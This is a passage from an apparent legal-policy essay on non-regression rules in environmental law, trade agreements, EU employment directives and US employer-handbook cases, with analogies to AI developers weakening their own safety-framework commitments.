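The Czech Republic had a similar problem with solar subsidies. It designed them in 2005 expecting 15 gigawatt-hours of solar power by 2010, but the price of panels collapsed and the country produced 616. Electricity bills rose sharply, and the government cut the support. This was a regression if measured by the subsidy, but not if measured by the output the subsidy was meant to produce. Mitchell and Munro want any future clause to specify how it treats forecasting mistakes like these.

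### Hungary's two-step test

Hungary has one of the strictest versions of the non-regression principle. The *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 32 (iv)*, published by GNHRE, an academic network on human rights and the environment, describes almost thirty years of rulings by the country's Constitutional Court. Katalin Sulyok, who wrote the commentary, advises Hungary's ombudsman for future generations.

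The Court first compares the old law with the new one to see whether the legal guarantees have become less effective. It looks at "actual realities rather than theoretical possibilities". If parliament abolished permits for household wells but kept a rule against draining the aquifer, the aquifer would have the same protection on paper. But the water authority would no longer know who was drilling and could hardly enforce the rule, so the Court would find that protection had fallen.

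If a measure has reduced protection, the Court accepts it only if it aims to protect a competing human right or serve a goal in the constitution. Sparing people paperwork does not count, although governments often give that reason. The measure must also be necessary and proportionate. If some villages had no other source of drinking water, parliament might be able to invoke their residents' rights, but it would have to explain why it could not exempt only those villages and keep the permits everywhere else.

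The wells are a real case, though the villages are invented. The Court blocked or struck down all of the measures below.

| Existing protection | Measure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Households needed a permit to drill a well | An amendment abolished the permit | 13/2018, before the law took effect |
| Authorities could restrict logging in private forests | The Forest Act narrowed their powers | 14/2020 |
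| The state owned sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected habitats | The state planned to privatise them | 28/2017 |
| A Formula 1 racetrack had to meet noise standards | A decree exempted it | 17/2018 |
| National park directorates had rights to manage conservation land | An act removed certain sites from their management | 16/2015 |

A list of victories shows that the test can defeat a regression, but not how often the Court lets one stand. The Court also applies the principle to procedures and institutions, so Parliament cannot weaken the body that enforces pollution limits, even if it keeps every limit. The US appliance law, by contrast, bans weakening the number in a standard but not its enforcement. The Hungarian approach catches more regressions, but it is harder for judges to apply because they must predict how a law will work instead of comparing two numbers.

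Belgium has a milder non-regression rule. Its constitution protects the right to a healthy environment, and in 2006 its Constitutional Court accepted that this right creates a "standstill" obligation. A reduction in protection breaches the obligation only if it is substantial and no public interest justifies it.

The word "substantial" makes the choice of baseline more important. Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe, an adviser to France's highest administrative court whose work Pecchioli discusses, would measure each change against the law immediately before it. If the Belgian test used that baseline, a series of small cuts might never count as a breach.

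### French decrees and permits

France wrote the principle of non-regression into article L110-1 of its Environmental Code in August 2016. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had defined it as ruling out any reduction in environmental protection. The final text allows only "constant improvement" in protection, taking account of current scientific and technical knowledge.

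Senators and deputies who opposed the law challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes against the constitution. As the Sénat's *Décisions n° 2016-735 et 2016-737 DC du 4 août 2016* (2016) reports, they argued among other things that the non-regression principle had no legal content. The Conseil disagreed and upheld the principle. It said that the principle binds the government when it makes regulations, and that parliament could still amend or repeal measures it had adopted provisionally as a precaution. An ordinary statute had created the principle, so a later statute could depart from it.

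The principle soon proved binding on the government. Three days after the law, the government issued a decree that changed which building projects need an environmental assessment. Until then, assessments had been mandatory for motor racetracks of 4 hectares or more and for sports and leisure facilities for more than 5,000 people. An environmental authority decided case by case for smaller tracks and for facilities holding between 1,000 and 5,000. The decree moved the larger projects to case-by-case review and exempted the smaller ones.

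After a local environmental federation sued, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, allowed the change for large projects in *Fédération Allier Nature* (2017), because those likely to do significant harm would still have to undergo an assessment. But it annulled the exemption for small projects. The government could remove a type of project from review only if projects of that type were unlikely to affect the environment or health significantly, and even a small racetrack might have a significant effect if built beside a vulnerable habitat.

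Only evidence that the exemption was harmless could have justified it. The Conseil d'État did not apply a proportionality test, so it did not weigh the habitat against the cost of paperwork or the benefits of new stadiums. The judges struck the two size limits out of the decree, which left tracks and facilities of every size subject to case-by-case review. For sports facilities, this was stricter than the old rule, which had not covered those for 1,000 people or fewer.

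The principle does not apply directly to individual permits. A week after the racetrack decision, the Tribunal administratif de La Réunion (2017), a lower court on the French Indian Ocean island, heard a challenge to the authorisation of an animal park. It held that opponents could not invoke the principle against a decision that was not a regulation, so opponents of an individual permit would have to rely on other law. In the United States, by contrast, the Clean Water Act protects the limits in a single factory's permit.

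### One pesticide ban and three attempts to loosen it

The Charter of the Environment, part of the French constitution, limits Parliament's freedom. Article 1 gives everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health. When opponents of a 2020 law asked the Conseil constitutionnel (2020) to recognise non-regression as a constitutional principle, it relied on article 1 instead. Pecchioli explains that Parliament may change or repeal earlier laws as long as it does not strip constitutional rights of their legal guarantees.

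Three disputes over the same baseline show how this works. The 2016 law that created the non-regression principle also banned neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, from September 2018. *Loi réintroduisant les néonicotinoïdes* (Grimonprez and Bouchema, 2020) explains that the chemicals disorient bees, so they cannot find their way back to the hive.

In 2020, parliament allowed temporary exceptions for sugar beet, which was then suffering from a virus spread by aphids. Ministers could grant these exceptions only until 1 July 2023. Opposition deputies challenged the law, but the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it in *Decision no. 2020-809 DC of 10 December 2020* (2020).

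The next attempt, the 2025 Duplomb law, was much broader. It would have allowed exceptions for acetamiprid and two related pesticides. Its supporters wanted to relieve farmers of constraints, and the agriculture ministry described the permitted use as controlled. A petition against the law gathered more than 2.1 million signatures, according to *Censure de la loi Duplomb* (2025), a statement by the human rights group LDH.

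On 7 August 2025, the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the exceptions. Parliament had not confined them to crops under serious threat or set an end date, and they covered spraying as well as treated seeds. According to a later bill in the Sénat by opponents of the law, the Conseil ruled this way because the exceptions deprived the right in article 1 of its legal guarantees.

Parliament tried again within a year. On 21 July 2026 it passed a farm law that allowed two of the pesticides, acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, as exceptions for certain crops only (David, 2026, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole*). This time the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the exceptions. Jeunes Agriculteurs and FNSEA, two farming unions that had wanted the pesticides back, welcomed the decision on 14 August in *Loi d'urgence agricole* (2026).

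The narrower drafting probably explains the different outcome. One earlier bill, on which the Conseil d'État gave an opinion, would have limited the exception to cherries, apples and hazelnuts, for three years, and only in response to a serious threat to production. The constitutional test thus required parliament to specify which farmers needed the chemicals, but did not prevent the chemicals from being used. La France insoumise, a left-wing party, announced a repeal bill for 29 October, according to LCP's *Acétamipride*.

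### Brazil and the Inter-American Court

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court stopped a rollback much faster. In September 2020, the national environment council voted to repeal 2002 rules that protected mangroves, coastal scrub and the edges of reservoirs. The government argued that the 2012 Forest Code had made the rules obsolete. Opposition parties sued, and in late October Justice Rosa Weber suspended the repeal, which restored the old rules. The full court confirmed the suspension and in 2021 ruled the repeal unconstitutional. The interim order mattered most, because a developer could have cleared a mangrove swamp long before the final judgment.

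Courts can also remove protection. Prieur mentions that in April 2012 Panama's Supreme Court provisionally suspended the protected status of the mangroves in Panama Bay.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the non-regression principle its fullest international statement on 29 May 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change that Chile and Colombia requested. According to *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), states must not reverse, delay or curtail the results of measures that people's rights require. Any setback in climate or environmental policy that harms human rights must be exceptional, rest on objective criteria, and be necessary and proportionate.

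A 2026 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, describes the opinion as making existing protection "a floor, not a ceiling". That slightly overstates the opinion, because the Court allows exceptions. The Court also did not review a particular rollback, so nobody yet knows how strictly it would judge a government's reasons for one. The opinion does cover delay, which is useful because a government can weaken a standard by postponing it, as EPA has proposed to do with two of its PFAS limits.

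### Binding later majorities

The oldest objection to non-regression is that one generation should not rule the next. Thomas Paine denied in the 1790s that any generation could bind "posterity to the 'end of time'", and French revolutionaries put a similar idea into a draft declaration of rights in 1793. If voters elect a parliament that wants cheaper food and accepts more pesticides, it seems undemocratic for an earlier parliament to prevent that choice.

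Prieur replies that a repeal can bind later generations too, because they will have to live in the damaged environment. This is persuasive when the damage is permanent, since no later majority can bring back an extinct species. It is much less persuasive for noise limits at a racetrack, which the next parliament can restore. The catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address would mostly cause permanent damage.

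Prieur also denies that he wants to freeze the law. If an endangered species recovers, states can take it off the protected list, and if a banned chemical turns out to be harmless, they can lift the ban. These exceptions let a state respond to new facts but not to new preferences, so they would not allow a majority that accepts the science on bees to weaken the law because it prefers to protect the hazelnut harvest.

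That is a serious limitation for elected parliaments. It matters less for a company, whose managers have no mandate from voters to decide how much risk the public should bear. An exception for new facts would also address much of METR's case for keeping safety frameworks easy to revise.

Proportionality review gives parliaments more room, because it lets them weigh other interests against the environment. In Pecchioli's account, a legislature may step forwards, sideways or even backwards if it can justify the step. Critics object that this hands political choices to judges. She replies that these critics themselves accept judicial intervention when the law is clear or fundamental rights are at stake, and that non-regression becomes quite precise once a court knows how to measure a step back. The Australian and Czech examples suggest that such steps are hard to measure. The Econogy Project's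 *The principle of non-regression* defends the principle on different grounds, arguing that it would harm representative democracy less than an environmental state of emergency would. That is probably true, but it is an easy standard to meet.

A majority's freedom to weaken environmental protections depends on which reasons the court will accept. French legislators who lost in court in August 2025 had secured a narrower version of their pesticide law by August 2026. A Hungarian majority that only wants fewer permits cannot succeed through more careful drafting, because the Constitutional Court does not accept that aim as a justification.

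## Treaty panels and the EU court on lowering labour standards

The anti-regression rule in trade and investment agreements is narrower than the environmental principle, but it is very widespread. Mitchell and Munro (2019), in *No Retreat*, counted more than 130 countries with at least one investment agreement that discourages states from relaxing environmental protection to attract investors. Many trade agreements apply the same idea to labour law. Governments seldom enforce these clauses. Panels have decided two disputes under the general labour provisions of trade agreements, one brought against Guatemala and the other against South Korea, and neither panel ruled on whether a state had weakened its labour law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on actual reductions in workers' protection, but under a different clause in EU employment directives, which it has read narrowly.

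### What the trade clause forbids

The earliest example, in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1992, called it inappropriate to attract investment by relaxing environmental measures and said that a party "should not waive or otherwise derogate from" them for that purpose. Mitchell and Munro found that later treaties have moved from "should" towards a binding "shall". Some treaties still use weaker wording. For example, *Trade and Sustainable Development* (2026), a treaty chapter that India's Department of Commerce published, only requires each party to "make efforts towards ensuring that it does not weaken" protection to encourage trade.

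Suppose a country that exports shirts requires employers to pay 50% extra for overtime, and its government wants to help the exporters. Parliament could cut the premium to 25%. Alternatively, the labour ministry could leave the law unchanged and either exempt one industrial park or stop sending inspectors.

In *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties*, Akdogan (2026) compares the labour clauses the EU has signed or negotiated, and reports that the newest agreements forbid governments to weaken their labour law, waive or derogate from it, or enforce it poorly. The agreements with Central America, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada forbid waivers, derogations and poor enforcement, but not weakening the law itself. On Akdogan's reading, a government would breach one of these four agreements by excusing a single shirt factory from the overtime premium, but could abolish the premium for every factory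 in the country, as long as it respected international minimum standards. This resembles the difference between an AI developer breaking a commitment in its safety framework and deleting the commitment.

The clause also applies only if the government's conduct is linked to trade or investment. Some agreements cover conduct "in a manner affecting trade", which requires proof of an effect. Others cover conduct meant "to encourage" trade or investment, which requires proof of a purpose. If a government halves its labour inspectorate to save money and shirt exporters profit, it may breach a clause about effects but not one about purposes. If it offers an investor an exemption from overtime pay and the investor never comes, it may breach a clause about purposes but not one about effects.

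The table sets these kinds of conduct beside the two disputes.

| Conduct | Relevant duty | Panel ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament cuts the overtime premium | Not to weaken or reduce protection | None |
| The ministry exempts one industrial park | Not to waive or derogate from the law | None |
| Inspectors stop visiting factories | Not to fail to enforce the law | Guatemala, 2017 |
| The law denies some workers the right to join a union | To respect international labour principles | South Korea, 2021 |

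### Guatemala and the proof of a trade effect

In 2008, Guatemalan unions and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour law. Both countries belong to CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American states. The unions could not bring a case themselves, so they had to persuade the US government to bring one. The US requested a panel in August 2011, then suspended the case while the two governments negotiated an enforcement plan. Eight non-governmental entities later sent the panel their views, according to *In the Matter of Guatemala*, a timeline by the US Trade Representative. The panel ruled on 14 June 2017, nine years after the unions' complaint, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*.

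The United States accused Guatemala of breaching a separate duty, to enforce its labour law effectively, rather than of weakening that law. A government breaches this duty only if its failures form a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and affect trade among the member countries. The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel (2017) found that Guatemala had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, leaving 74 workers without the remedies judges had granted them. The United States still lost, because it could not show that a pattern of such failures affected trade.

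The panel asked whether a failure to enforce the law gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The advantage did not have to be large, Guatemala did not have to intend it, and the United States did not need the employer's accounts to prove it. But the panel refused to presume that every failure to protect a union saves an exporter money, since some effects may be "too brief, too localized or too small" to matter.

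Only one employer, the clothing manufacturer Avandia, met the test. In November 2006, it dismissed nine workers who made up the entire provisional committee of a new union. A court ordered their reinstatement eight days later. After nine months, two were back at work in lesser jobs and the other seven had not returned. The panel inferred that this had ended any real risk of collective bargaining at Avandia for a substantial period, and so had given the company an advantage.

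At another clothing company, Fribo, 15 workers lost their jobs after an attempt to start collective bargaining. They returned about three months after the court's order, though seven never got the back pay they were owed. The panel wanted evidence from the workers or the union about how the delay had affected organising, but had none. The case of Solesa, a rubber producer, was even weaker. The United States showed that Guatemala exported rubber, but there was almost no evidence that Solesa itself exported to other CAFTA-DR countries.

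The failure at Avandia was not enough to win the case, because a single failure was not "recurring" and the panel lacked evidence that it was "sustained". The panel was willing to assume that the eight failures together formed a recurring course, but it had no evidence that this course had affected trade. A second claim, about poor labour inspections, also failed. Most of its allegations concerned events after the United States had asked for the panel, so they could not establish a breach. Of the allegations about earlier events, the panel accepted only that Guatemala had failed to penalise Fribo for obstructing inspectors in 2007.

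The International Labor Rights Forum reported in *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* (2018) that three labour-law experts who analysed the decision concluded that the panel "got it wrong". The panel could hardly ignore the trade requirement, because it is in the treaty, but it had more freedom over how much proof to demand. It accepted that dismissing union members in reprisal tends to frighten the rest of a workforce, so it could have presumed that an exporter that did this with impunity gained an advantage, and let Guatemala rebut the presumption. The panel did put the burden on the government on another issue, holding that a government that blames limited resources must show that its choice of priorities was genuine, because the government has the evidence.

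The United States changed the burden of proof in its next major agreement, the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. Under the December 2019 amendments, a panel must presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise.

### South Korea and a duty with no baseline

The EU took a different route against South Korea, whose law excluded self-employed and dismissed workers from its definition of a worker, so they could not set up or join a union. In July 2019, the EU requested a panel of experts under their free trade agreement. It relied on article 13.4.3, which commits each party to respect freedom of association and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the fundamental conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

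On 20 January 2021, the panel found parts of the Korean law inconsistent with freedom of association. It also found that Korea's efforts to ratify four outstanding conventions had been slow but sufficient. The EU did not have to show that Korea had once treated these workers better. A duty to meet an outside standard doesn't depend on past protection, so it applies even where protection was always too low, but it doesn't stop a state from lowering generous protection to that standard.

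Korea objected that the EU had shown no effect on trade, and the EU didn't try to show one. The agreement's chapter on labour and the environment covers measures affecting "trade-related aspects of labour", except where it provides otherwise. The panel held that article 13.4.3 was an exception. It reasoned that a promise to abolish all forced labour can't cover only export industries, and that a country can't ratify an ILO convention for exporters alone.

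Sabitha (2024), in *Adjudicating Sustainability Standards under FTAs*, objects that this describes the ILO's rules rather than the trade agreement's. A treaty can adopt only part of a universal standard, as the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property did when it left out authors' moral rights. This is a good objection to the panel's reasoning, though the panel may still have reached a sensible result. *Enforceable social clauses in trade agreements with bite* views the panel more favourably, emphasising that it did not consider freedom of association too vague to apply, because ILO bodies had already worked out what it requires.

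The decision offers little help to a future complaint about weakened labour law. Peers (2021) explains that a separate provision of the agreement, article 13.7, covers lowering standards and failing to enforce them, and has its own explicit trade requirement. Akdogan notes that the panel recognised this difference, and expects that later panels may apply the stricter Guatemala test to article 13.7.

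Korea only had to make its "best efforts" to accommodate the panel's recommendations, but it ratified three of the four conventions in 2021. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* treats this as a result of the case. The dispute probably helped, but the panel had acknowledged that Korea had been taking steps towards ratification since 2017, so some of the ratifications might have happened anyway.

### The EU-UK agreement

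During the Brexit negotiations, the EU feared that Britain would cut its standards and undersell European companies. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020 therefore has firmer provisions than the EU's agreement with Korea. Under article 387, neither side may "weaken or reduce" its labour and social protection below the level in place on 31 December 2020, when the transition period ended, if doing so affects trade or investment. A footnote in the law firm Travers Smith's copy of the text, *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, excludes social security and pensions. Article 391 applies the same rule to the environment and climate.

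The fixed date prevents a government from getting around the baseline through a series of small cuts, because a panel would compare each new law with the law as it stood in 2020. But it also leaves later improvements unprotected. If Britain had raised redundancy pay by a fifth in 2023, it could remove the increase without falling below the baseline. The climate provisions, which Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change* reproduces, have the same problem. They define the EU's level of protection by its target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030. The EU has since raised that target to 55%, but it could return to 40% without breaching this baseline.

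Failing to enforce the law also counts as a reduction under article 387, which does not require a sustained or recurring course of conduct. *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU-UK TCA* (Ortino, 2022), a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, concludes that a single breach may be enough if the complainant proves a trade effect. Guatemala's failure to enforce its law at Avandia might therefore have breached this clause.

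A panel of experts hears complaints under either article. The losing government doesn't have to follow the panel's particular recommendations. But if it fails to bring its conduct into line with the agreement, the other side may suspend trade benefits up to the value of the harm, which is a stronger remedy than Korea faced.

Article 411 separately lets either side take "rebalancing" measures, probably tariffs, without proving that the other side broke a promise. The text, reproduced in *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020), allows them if "significant divergences" in labour, environmental, climate or subsidy rules cause "material impacts on trade or investment". The measures must be strictly necessary, proportionate and based on reliable evidence. The other side can take the dispute to a tribunal, which has 30 days to rule.

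Suppose the EU introduces costly new rules on factory heat and Britain leaves its own unchanged. Although Britain hasn't lowered its standards, the EU could still take rebalancing measures if the difference materially affects trade. Rebalancing protects a government that raises its standards against a competitor that doesn't. A competitor clause in an AI safety framework instead lets a developer under the same pressure lower its own safeguards.

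Neither side appears to have used these powers, though the EU raised concerns about a 2023 British law, since repealed, that let employers require some staff to work during strikes. To win a case, the EU would have had to show that weaker strikes affected trade or investment between the two sides. That might have been difficult because the law mainly concerned public services.

### The EU's own environmental retreat

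Akdogan argues that the EU is now breaching the clauses it persuaded other countries to sign. The EU has twice delayed its deforestation law, which requires companies to show that goods such as beef and coffee did not come from recently cleared forest. It has let carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027 instead of meeting a target every year. It has also exempted about 90% of importers from its carbon charge on imported goods and excluded most companies from its sustainability reporting rules.

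The trade link may be easier to prove here than it was in Guatemala, because the European Commission openly presented many of these changes as a way to make European companies more competitive and attract investment. Those statements are especially relevant to the clauses about purpose. A breach would be harder to prove if a government weakened the same laws without explaining why.

It is less clear that every change lowers protection. The Commission says the carbon charge still covers 99% of the relevant emissions, so the exemption may save thousands of small importers paperwork with little harm to the climate. The carmakers' averaging period is similar to replacing the paper mill's daily limit with a monthly average, and a panel would have to work out whether total emissions rise. The deforestation law is a stronger example because Parliament and the member states had already adopted it.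 Companies did not yet have to comply, but the US air-conditioner case shows that a court can treat a published standard as the baseline before it takes effect.

Akdogan also argues that repeated delays amount to a failure to enforce the law. This is the weakest claim, since officials can't enforce a duty that has not yet begun. A better argument relies on the promise in some agreements, such as those with Georgia and Moldova, that the parties "shall continue to improve" their environmental laws. That promise has no trade requirement, and it is hard to call postponing an improvement improving. But Akdogan concedes that nobody has defined how often a party must improve its law or when it has done enough.

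The larger obstacle is that only another government can bring a treaty case, and the governments most affected may prefer the weaker law. Brazil, for instance, repeatedly called for delays to the deforestation rules because they threatened its exports. An environmental group that wanted the original timetable back could not bring one itself.

### Complaints about single workplaces in Mexico

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement took effect in July 2020 with a much faster procedure, the rapid-response labour mechanism. It lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory, mine or office where workers cannot freely join a union or bargain collectively. By early 2025, the United States had used it more than thirty times.

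Unions and others can petition the US government, which aims to review each petition within 30 days. If the US takes up the case, Mexico has ten days to say whether it will investigate and 45 days to complete its review. In the meantime, the US can delay the final customs bill on the workplace's goods, so the company doesn't know what it will owe. If the two governments can't agree on a remedy, a panel can examine the case. The US may then withdraw the tariff preference for the company's goods or impose penalties, and after repeated violations it can refuse the goods entry.

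An early case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, in central Mexico. In April 2021, officials stopped a workers' vote on their union contract after finding evidence of destroyed ballots. The United States invoked the mechanism on 12 May, the governments agreed a plan in July, and the workers rejected the contract in a new vote in August. They elected an independent union in February 2022. Tridonex agreed in 2021 to give severance and back pay to at least 154 workers dismissed from its car-parts plant in Matamoros.

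These cases took months, whereas the Guatemala dispute took nine years. One reason is that the United States doesn't have to prove that a violation gave the employer a competitive advantage. The workplace only has to belong to a covered sector and make goods or supply services that cross the border or compete with those that do. Another reason is that the threatened penalty falls on the company that can fix the problem.

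In April 2024, the mechanism's first panel rejected a US complaint about the San Martín mine in Zacatecas for lack of jurisdiction, because Mexico's older labour law governed the long-running dispute there. The mechanism is lopsided, since Mexico can use it against a US workplace only if the employer is already under an enforced order of the US National Labor Relations Board.

It isn't an anti-regression rule, because a complaint concerns whether workers enjoy certain legal rights now, not whether they used to enjoy more. Nor does it enforce employers' voluntary promises to their staff. But it shows that a trade agreement can put pressure directly on a company if a government controls something the company needs, in this case access to the US market.

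### The clauses in EU employment directives

A directive is an EU law that sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own rules to meet it. Employment directives usually set minimum standards, and a government whose standards are already higher could use a new directive as an excuse to lower them. For example, if a directive required three weeks of training leave and a country already offered five, its government might cut the leave to three and tell workers that the EU had required the change.

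Many EU employment directives contain a clause against lowering labour standards. The agreement on fixed-term work, which a 1999 directive made binding, provides that implementing it "shall not constitute valid grounds for reducing the general level of protection" for workers in its field. The Court of Justice has interpreted this wording as prohibiting a reduction only if it is connected to implementing the directive and affects the general level of protection.

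*Mangold v Helm* (2005) shows how much the first condition leaves out. German law restricted fixed-term contracts but let employers use them freely for workers aged 60 or over. Germany lowered that age to 58, and then temporarily to 52. Werner Mangold, who was 56, challenged his eight-month contract.

The Court interpreted "implementation" broadly enough to cover later amendments as well as the law that first puts a directive into effect, so a government can't avoid the clause just by waiting a few years. But the Court accepted that Germany had lowered the age to help older people find work, not to implement the agreement, so the clause did not apply, regardless of how much protection workers in their fifties had lost.

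Mangold won on another ground, age discrimination. The Court held that the German rule was discriminatory because it exposed everyone over 52 to insecure contracts, regardless of their situation in the labour market. As in the French pesticide case of 2025, a claim based on a substantive right succeeded after a claim based on a rule against lowering protection had failed. However, a substantive right protects people only against reductions that violate that right.

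In *Angelidaki* (2009), the Court explained the second condition. Workers on fixed-term contracts with Greek local authorities wanted permanent status. A 1920 Greek law had allowed judges to treat a fixed-term contract, even a worker's first, as permanent if nothing about the job justified a time limit. A 2004 decree, which implemented the EU agreement in the public sector, protected only workers with successive contracts.

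The connection with the directive was much closer here than in *Mangold*, but the Court said that a reduction must be large enough to affect the national rules on fixed-term work as a whole. Public employees with a single contract might be too small a group. The Court left the final assessment to the Greek courts, which also had to consider whether new safeguards elsewhere in the decree made up for the loss.

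This approach compares the whole package of protections, unlike the American appliance law, which protects each standard separately. It lets a government reorganise its employment law without preserving every old provision. But a few hundred workers can lose an important right because thousands of others have lost nothing, or because the law now gives a different benefit.

The Court also held that the clause was not precise enough for workers to rely on directly in national courts. Greek courts had to interpret Greek law in line with the clause as far as they could, but they could not use the clause alone to set aside a statute that plainly reduced protection.

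## Cases on employers that withdraw their own published promises

A safety framework is a promise that a private company chose to make, so US employment law offers a closer parallel than treaties and EU directives, which bind governments. Many employers publish staff policies that no law requires, such as a promise to dismiss people only for good reason, and some later withdraw them. Courts in many states treat some of these policies as binding while they last. But by 2000, most of the state courts that had considered the question let employers withdraw such a policy without employees' consent, as long as they gave reasonable notice. Arizona and a few other states required consent. In all of these states, the people who could sue were employees to whom the company had made the promise. People whom an AI model might harm usually have no such relationship with its developer.

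### How a staff handbook became a contract

American employment is normally "at will": the employer can dismiss the worker, or the worker can leave, at any time and without a good reason. Michigan was the first state to hold that an employer's own policies could change this rule, according to *Toussaint v Blue Cross* (2009), a Michigan Bar Journal article about the 1980 case of that name.

When Toussaint joined Blue Cross, a health insurer, he asked about job security. The company assured him he could stay as long as he did his job, and gave him a manual which said that company policy was to dismiss staff who had completed their probation "for just cause only". Blue Cross later dismissed him, and a jury found in his favour. An appeals court set the verdict aside because it thought an employer could always end a contract with no fixed term. The state's Supreme Court reinstated the verdict.

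Blue Cross had to follow its published policy even if Toussaint had not bargained for it or known its details. The court reasoned that publishing the policy had gained the company "an orderly, cooperative and loyal work force", and that it could not take that benefit and then ignore the policy. Other states reached a similar result through ordinary contract law, treating the handbook as an offer that employees accept by continuing to work when they could have looked for a job elsewhere.

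Only some statements in a handbook count as promises. In Arizona, a statement creates an obligation only if an employee could reasonably read it as a commitment, so a mere description of the company's current practices does not. Michigan courts look for a "clear and unequivocal" assurance. In 2024, the Michigan Supreme Court held that a jury could find one in a statement that the employer would not dismiss a worker "other than for a proper cause". A judge would have to sort the statements in a safety framework in the same way. Anthropic's policy, for example, mixes commitments with goals that the company says are not binding.

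### Pacific Bell's job-security policy

The California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) concerned a conditional promise. In 1986, the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if their jobs disappeared, it would retrain them and move them to other management posts. It would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In notes on the policy, the company said that this condition was not an "easy out" and referred to "a serious financial situation".

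In January 1990, the chief executive warned managers that the policy might not last. In October 1991, the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. It offered severance to managers who left and better pensions to those who stayed.

Sixty former managers who had stayed on under the new terms sued. Fifty-two lost because they had signed away their claims. The other eight won in a federal district court, where Pacific Bell chose not to argue that its business had undergone the kind of change the policy described. The company appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether an employer could end such a policy even though the condition it set had not occurred.

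The judges ruled, by four votes to three, that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits, such as a pension that staff have already earned. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and had given several months' notice.

The managers argued that the company had given them nothing in return for taking away their job security. The majority replied that Pacific Bell had made its original promise without getting one in return, so it could change the policy without giving the managers anything. The managers had accepted both the original policy and its replacement by continuing to work. The managers also argued that a promise is worthless if the company can withdraw it whenever it likes. The majority answered that the promise had value because the company had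 to keep it until withdrawing it. A manager whom Pacific Bell had laid off in 1988 without offering retraining, for example, could presumably have sued.

The majority's hardest point was the "so long as" clause, which seemed to fix how long the promise would last. The majority decided that the clause set no definite period, because nobody could reasonably measure whether the condition had occurred. Chief Justice George pointed out in dissent that a large company measures its own earnings all the time. Pacific Bell had itself called the condition "a specific economic standard" and conceded that the condition had not occurred.

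George also thought that the majority's rule would encourage employers to manipulate their staff. An employer could promise job security when skilled workers were scarce, to stop its staff from leaving, and then drop the promise in a downturn, when the staff needed it most. He would have allowed Pacific Bell to offer different terms to new recruits, or to offer its existing managers something in return for their consent.

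The dissent is more convincing about the clause, because Pacific Bell wrote it and assured its managers that it meant something. But the federal appeals court followed the majority, holding in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* in 2001 that the company had been entitled to end the policy.

Under the California rule, a vague condition makes a promise easier to withdraw. Pacific Bell accepted at the hearing that it could not have unilaterally cancelled a policy with a definite duration. Similarly, an AI developer whose contract with its staff included a promise to run safety tests until the end of 2028 would probably have to continue until then. If the contract instead promised tests "as long as competitive conditions allow", the developer could probably stop after giving notice, even if conditions had not changed.

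### Notice in Michigan, consent in Arizona

The California majority drew on an earlier Michigan case, *Bankey v. Storer*. Kenneth Bankey had been a salesman at Storer Broadcasting for 13 years. In its 1980 personnel digest, Storer said it could discharge employees "for cause". In January 1981, the company replaced this with a statement that employment was "at the will of the company", and on 23 March it dismissed Bankey for poor performance. A jury awarded him $55,000.

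The Michigan Supreme Court's *In Re Certified Question* (1989), which answered a question from the federal appeals court, held that an employer may withdraw such a policy even if it never reserved the right to do so. The judges thought staff should expect a "policy" to change, because the word normally means a flexible guide, not a permanent obligation. They also worried that if every change required each worker's consent, a company that had revised its handbook five times might owe different duties to people at neighbouring desks.

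The employer must give reasonable notice to everyone affected. A company that announces a policy with fanfare at noon can't revoke it with "a pennywhistle trill at midnight". The judges also didn't approve of changes made in bad faith, such as suspending the policy briefly to get rid of one person. Justice Levin, who largely agreed, thought that someone who had worked under the old policy for a significant time might deserve some remedy. The federal courts had to decide how this applied to Bankey, whom Storer had dismissed less than three months after the change.

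A duty to give notice would at least prohibit silent revisions, in which a developer changes a commitment without identifying the change in its own description of the new version. The developer could still weaken the commitment openly.

Ten years later, the Arizona Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Demasse v. ITT Corporation*. ITT Cannon, a defence contractor in the Phoenix area, had promised in its handbooks to lay off its newest workers first. In 1989 it added a clause that let it amend or cancel any policy, and its workers signed a form saying they had received the new handbook and would comply with it. In April 1993, ITT began choosing whom to lay off by ability and performance. Within about two weeks, it laid off four hourly workers who had joined between 1960 and 1979, while keeping people with less seniority. It laid off two more about nine months after the change.

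The Arizona judges treated the seniority promise as a contract term. To change it, ITT had to make an offer, obtain the workers' agreement and give them something in return. Coming to work the next day did not count as agreement, because a worker could then keep the old right only by resigning. The signed forms did not count either, because ITT had not told the workers that they were giving up existing rights. Nor did keeping the workers on count as giving them something in return. Otherwise, the judges wrote, the employer could cancel its promise by offering only to withdraw its "threat to breach its promise".

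One dissenting judge compared an employer to a government agency, which can change its rules for the future if it follows the proper procedure. The majority answered that a party to a contract has no such power. The comparison also helps employers less than it seems to, because the US environmental statutes forbid agencies to make some changes even through the proper procedure.

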